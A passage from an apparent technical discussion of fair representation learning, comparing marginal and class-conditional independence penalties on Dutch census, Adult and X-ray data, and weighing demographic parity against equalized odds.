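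A weak marginal penalty can also be useful, as the half-strength X-ray results show. It doesn't need outcome labels, which matters when a hospital wants to adapt a model to unlabelled images from a new scanner. Finding the right strength takes testing, though. On the Dutch data, weak penalties left the odds gap unchanged and strong ones increased it. On the Adult data, the gap was larger than with ordinary training at every penalty strength.

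The case for marginal independence is strongest when a data owner releases features to users it can't supervise. Class-conditional independence offers little protection there, because the features still reveal whatever the outcome reveals about the group. On the Dutch data, sex could be decoded from the class-conditional features with an AUC of 0.68. A user who wanted to discriminate could exploit that, and wouldn't care about the error rates for the intended task. Lechner and colleagues accept that marginal independence prevents such a user from violating parity, as long as the population is fixed and the designer knows its distribution.

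Approximate independence gives only limited protection. If a score that predicts sex has an AUC of 0.62 and is roughly normally distributed in each group, a user can choose a cutoff that selects men and women at rates about 17 percentage points apart. Adding random noise to the features can also fail, because averaging several noisy versions cancels the noise. In the exploration by Parikh and colleagues, one method that added noise passed the tests when the auditor had a single noisy version of each X-ray but failed when the auditor had several.

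Finally, equal selection rates may be the goal. Jones and colleagues note that researchers first developed fair representations to enforce parity, and Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring and equal error rates in criminal justice. Parity is also easier to defend when the recorded outcomes are biased, as they might be in the lending example, because equalized odds would then compare error rates calculated from the wrong labels. An employer that makes the final decisions can equalize selection rates by adjusting the final score, so it doesn't need independent features.
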